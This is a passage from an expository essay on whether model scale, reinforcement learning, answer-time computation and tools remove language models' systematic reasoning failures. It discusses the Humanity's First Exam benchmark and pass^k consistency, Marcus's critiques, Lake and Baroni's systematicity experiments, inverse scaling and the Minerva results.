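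Renumbering the disks may similarly disguise the puzzle for a model. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the ordinary eight-disk towers in the Apple tests. Raju and Netrapalli's formula, fitted to the same model on renumbered disks, predicts a success rate of only about 0.2% for the 255 moves that eight disks require. The prompts and methods also differed, so the numbering may not explain the whole gap. Kotovsky and colleagues also measured mainly how long people took, while the tests of models count mistakes.

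## Whether scale and training remove the failures

Newer models do much better on many tasks similar to the ones that earlier models failed, such as four-digit multiplication in 2023 and the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 2025. Their developers may have fixed the underlying weakness or only the published examples of it. Humanity's First Exam (HFE), a benchmark that Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in November 2026, helps distinguish these possibilities because it tests whether a model answers new, easy questions correctly every time.

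### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts in which people showed leading models making absurd mistakes. They grouped the mistakes under 23 basic abilities and wrote new questions for each. Every question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to be surprising. One question shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

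The final set has 544 prompts covering 20 of the abilities, grouped into 136 families that each contain one original question and three close variations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The team tested 18 models, running each prompt six times without web search or code.

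Most benchmarks report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, in 2024 for testing customer-service agents. It is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model answers a prompt n times and is right c times, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

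pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six attempts there are 15 ways to choose four. If five of the six were right, every choice of four includes a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
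| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

HFE's main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer each of the four prompts in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on this score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Because there are only 136 families, even Astra's score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way.

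The weakest model's family pass@4, which credits success in at least one of four attempts, was still nearly 99%. So the models differed far more in consistency than in their best performance. But pass@4 is a lenient measure, because someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

The scores do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This removed questions that were too easy, but it also kept some that a model had missed by chance. A question that each of the five models gets wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in the 20 attempts (1 − 0.99^20).

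Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress by frontier models on the test over six months. Some of this progress may come from how the questions were selected in May and June 2026. The five models used in the selection start at a disadvantage compared with later models, because each original question had been missed by at least one of the five.

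### Whether the mistakes cluster

If Astra's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every prompt, its 97.8% on single attempts would imply a family score of 0.978^16, or about 70%. Its actual score was 92.4%. For the top five, the same calculation gives 52% to 72%, but their actual average was 85.8%.

Astra's mistakes therefore cluster in a few families, and it was nearly perfect on most. All of its wrong answers came from the 7.6% of cases in which it failed a family. Since 2.2% of its answers were wrong overall, about 29% were wrong within those cases (2.2 / 7.6).

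These errors recur in the same places, unlike the scattered slips of a person who adds every column the same way. But the top five models all reached 100% on family pass@4, so the questions were not beyond them. Clustered errors can also come from misperception rather than faulty reasoning. Another HFE question shows coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. A person who can count but misses a faint wisp of steam will probably miss it again on a second look.

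Much of the clustering may come from pictures, as 73% of all wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Faisal attributes 31% to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, perhaps because writing more steps cannot recover a detail that the model never picked up from the image.

HFE measures little about arithmetic, since only three families, or 12 prompts, test general calculation. A model that got all 12 wrong and everything else right would still score 97.8% on single attempts, the same as Astra. Another eight families test following symbolic rules, and 13 test obeying constraints, such as an instruction to avoid something the model would normally write. If the overall split between visual and other mistakes also held for Astra, only about 0.6% of its answers would be wrong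 for non-visual reasons. That rate is low for questions chosen because models had failed them, but too high for someone who needs thousands of correct answers in a row.

Four people answered each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three got it right. According to Faisal, these raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models, though the comparison is rough because the models' scores also cover the variations. The raters did not repeat the questions, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with Astra's 92.4%. Raising 0.908 to the 16th power gives 21%, but this treats mistakes as independent. People's mistakes would cluster too, and a person who remembers her first answer will usually give it again. The evidence supports the claim that most people can answer these questions, but it does not show that they answer them more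 consistently than Astra.

### Repaired failures and new ones

The 2026 survey by Song and colleagues gives reasons to expect such weaknesses to last. It classifies many failures as fundamental, meaning that they come from how language models are built and trained and so affect many tasks. One example is proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information. If a text repeatedly changes an item's value, a model asked for the latest value may give an earlier one. People do this too, but the survey cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and Sun in which models did it far more.

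Song and colleagues trace biases like the content effect to three sources. Training text contains people's biased reasoning. Attention only to earlier text makes the order of information matter. Further training on human ratings can reward answers that appeal to biased raters. Song and colleagues warn that a bias reduced in one setting often comes back when the context changes.

Much of the survey's evidence concerns older models, such as GPT-4 and o1-mini. A survey of failures also cannot show how common they are, because it collects the tests that models fail. Calling the failures "intrinsic to the architecture" is sometimes too strong. Agents have written exact adders into ordinary transformers, so at least for sums of moderate length, the errors come from what training produces.

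Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn rules only within the range of their examples. In a 1998 paper, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when given an odd number such as 1111, it tended to answer 1110. Each output digit had its own connections, and those for the last digit had learned only to produce 0. Marcus thought most people would see at once that the output should match the input. The training examples are equally consistent with the rule "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", so the network fit its data but generalised differently from a person.

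Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures in common-sense reasoning in 2020. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models would solve such problems and pointed out that newer models already passed many of the tests Marcus had used on earlier ones. Marcus replied that developers could have trained the newer models on the published examples and that new failures were still easy to find.

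Both could be right. Correcting a thousand known mistakes does little for the others unless it also changes how the model handles similar questions. But if any new failure counts as proof that the weakness remains, no amount of improvement could show otherwise. A better test is how hard new failures are to find. HFE keeps 432 of its prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. If people had to try ten times as many questions as a year earlier to find one failure, that would be evidence of general improvement, even if the model had failed on an easy question.

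The successes in mathematics are hard to explain as repairs, since nobody can train a model on the solution to an open problem. Kelly and colleagues themselves cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid motion. They also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) describes the claim as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November after working with Claude.

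The second result warrants more caution than the headlines suggested. The two reports differ on whether Alpöge proved the ordinary hypothesis or the generalised one, which is a stronger statement. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Even a confirmed proof would only partly answer Marcus's complaint, because solving one hard problem depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A mathematician needs a single good proof and can discard the failures, especially if software can recognise the good one. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices has no such check and needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

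When Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while cars with billions of hours of data still can't drive themselves everywhere. A commenter answered that the 17-year-old also has 17 years of experience. The exchange is about how much practice a system needs to learn something, not how many mistakes it makes afterwards.

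### Training for systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument predicts that new failures will keep appearing, since nothing guarantees that a network will be systematic, even if it happens to be. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni produced some of the best evidence on both sides, supporting this view in 2018 and challenging it in 2023.

The 2018 experiment trained networks to turn simple commands into actions. The training examples contained "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of other verbs, such as "walk twice". The networks then had to carry out combinations like "jump twice". They got about 1% right at best, although anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can do this.

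The 2023 paper *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* tested 25 people on a similar task with invented words. The participants saw 14 instructions paired with rows of coloured circles, and had to work out the circles for ten new instructions. For example, if "dax" stood for a red circle, "lug" stood for a blue one, and "lug fep" produced three blue circles, then "dax fep" should produce three red ones. Another word reversed the order of the phrases on either side of it. On average, people gave exactly the right row about 81% of the time.

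Lake and Baroni then trained a small, standard transformer on 100,000 miniature languages of this kind. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them was useless. In each language, the network received a few examples in its input and had to answer new instructions. After training, it was right about 82% of the time in languages it had never seen, without any change to its weights. According to *Nature*'s news report, GPT-4 failed between 42% and 86% of the time on the same task, depending on how the researchers presented it.

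The network also made mistakes similar to people's, such as putting the circles in the order of the words when the rule required the reverse. These mistakes are weaker evidence than its accuracy, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training examples.

The experiment shows that an ordinary network can behave systematically, but not that its architecture guarantees it will, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. The same transformer would have failed with different training. Children also don't train on 100,000 miniature languages, though they may get comparable practice in using new words from everyday life.

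The method also helped only with the kinds of generalisation the network had been trained on. In further tests, it brought errors below 1% when a familiar word appeared in a new combination, but it failed when the answer had to be longer than those in training. Developers can apparently train for a kind of systematicity if they know the model lacks it, as when training on running totals enabled a small network to multiply. Marcus objects that nobody knows all the kinds in advance.

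### Model size and data

"Scaling" can refer to at least four changes: adding parameters, training on more or different text, adding reinforcement learning, and letting the model do more computation before it answers. Developers often make several of these changes at once.

The case for size rests on a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. If neither data nor training time holds a model back, its average error in predicting the next token, L, falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

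L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduce the error by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is 0.84. The formula covers all kinds of text together, so it does not predict which mistakes will disappear. A model could improve a great deal on common sentences and still do badly in base 9.

On some tasks, larger models made more mistakes than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected 11 of these tasks in a 2023 paper, *Inverse Scaling*. One task was to redefine π as 462 and then give the first digit of π. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, presumably because they had learned the usual value more firmly. Another task tested the inference that Wason's participants missed with the 7 card: if John has a dog whenever he has a pet, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. However, when Jason Wei and colleagues tried still larger models, performance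 kept falling with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell and then rose.

A 2022 experiment at Google allows the effect of model size to be compared with the effects of other changes. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues took three sizes of the language model PaLM and trained them further on scientific papers and web pages with mathematical content, naming the resulting models Minerva. The table gives their accuracy on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. For the last column, each model answered each problem many times, and the researchers scored its most common answer.

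| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Larger models scored higher in every column, but the smallest Minerva did better than the largest PaLM, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the problems in 2021, they estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the trend with size continued. Minerva passed 40% a year later with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters. The forecast was wrong because developers changed the data and the method of answering as well as the size.

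Adding more training data of the same kind helps less than adding data that covers what the model is missing. Training GPT-3 on short multiplications did not teach it to do longer ones, and training it on rewordings of a fact did not teach it the fact in reverse. Models did better on reverse questions when their training text stated the facts in the other order. The evidence that added data helps is therefore strong, provided someone knows which data to add.

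### Reinforcement learning

In 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually clean test of reinforcement learning. The company took a model with only basic training on text and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it any worked solutions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model stayed the same size, but its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, so part of the gain came from more computation per answer.

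Reinforcement learning might teach a model new methods, or it might make the model use the ones it already has more consistently. To find out, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after this training. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original versions solved at least as many problems and often more.

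This is possible because pass@k, when k is large, gives credit even for problems the model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises that rate to 80% makes the model far more useful without adding to the set of problems it can solve. On this view, reinforcement learning narrows the same gap that HFE measures, between solving a problem sometimes and solving it every time.

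There are two reasons for doubt. First, answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts could get some right by guessing, though Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Second, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported later in 2025 that a small model, after much longer training than usual, could solve problems that its original version never solved in any number of attempts. Either way, the improvement in single-attempt accuracy is well established, at least for problems whose answers software can check.

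### Computation at answer time

The evidence is clearest for computation at answer time, because researchers can vary it without changing the model. GPT-5, for example, improved greatly at long multiplication when it could reason at length, although it probably needed reinforcement learning to use the extra tokens so well.

A model can also use more computation by answering several times and taking a vote, as in the last column of the Minerva table and the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a particular question and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority of nine independent attempts will be right about 90% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers its accuracy to about 27%. Voting would therefore correct some of Astra's clustered mistakes on HFE and make others more likely.

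The software around a model also determines what the model can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on interactive tasks that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software, which passes on only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second run used a lower reasoning setting and cost less ($19,000 compared with $26,000), so more computation does not explain the higher score. These tasks test exploration and planning more than deduction, but the result suggests that a low score may depend on the software as well as the model.

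### Tools and human aids

People also rely on tools for long calculations, and few people would think less of an accountant for using a calculator. Many arithmetic failures would disappear if models could always use Python. During the 2025 dispute over Apple's puzzles, Marcus conceded that many people would also fail with eight disks. But he added that people invented computers for such work, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability.

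He also argued, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), that models which write and run code are hybrids of the kind he had long recommended, with a neural network for flexible tasks and symbolic software for exact ones. If so, their success is not evidence that scaling up the network alone would have been enough. This dispute matters little to a user, as long as the model uses the tool when it needs to and copies the answer correctly.

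Tools might also help with pictures. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could already crop and enlarge an image as part of its reasoning. Because HFE did not allow code, its scores do not show how many of the visual mistakes this would have prevented.
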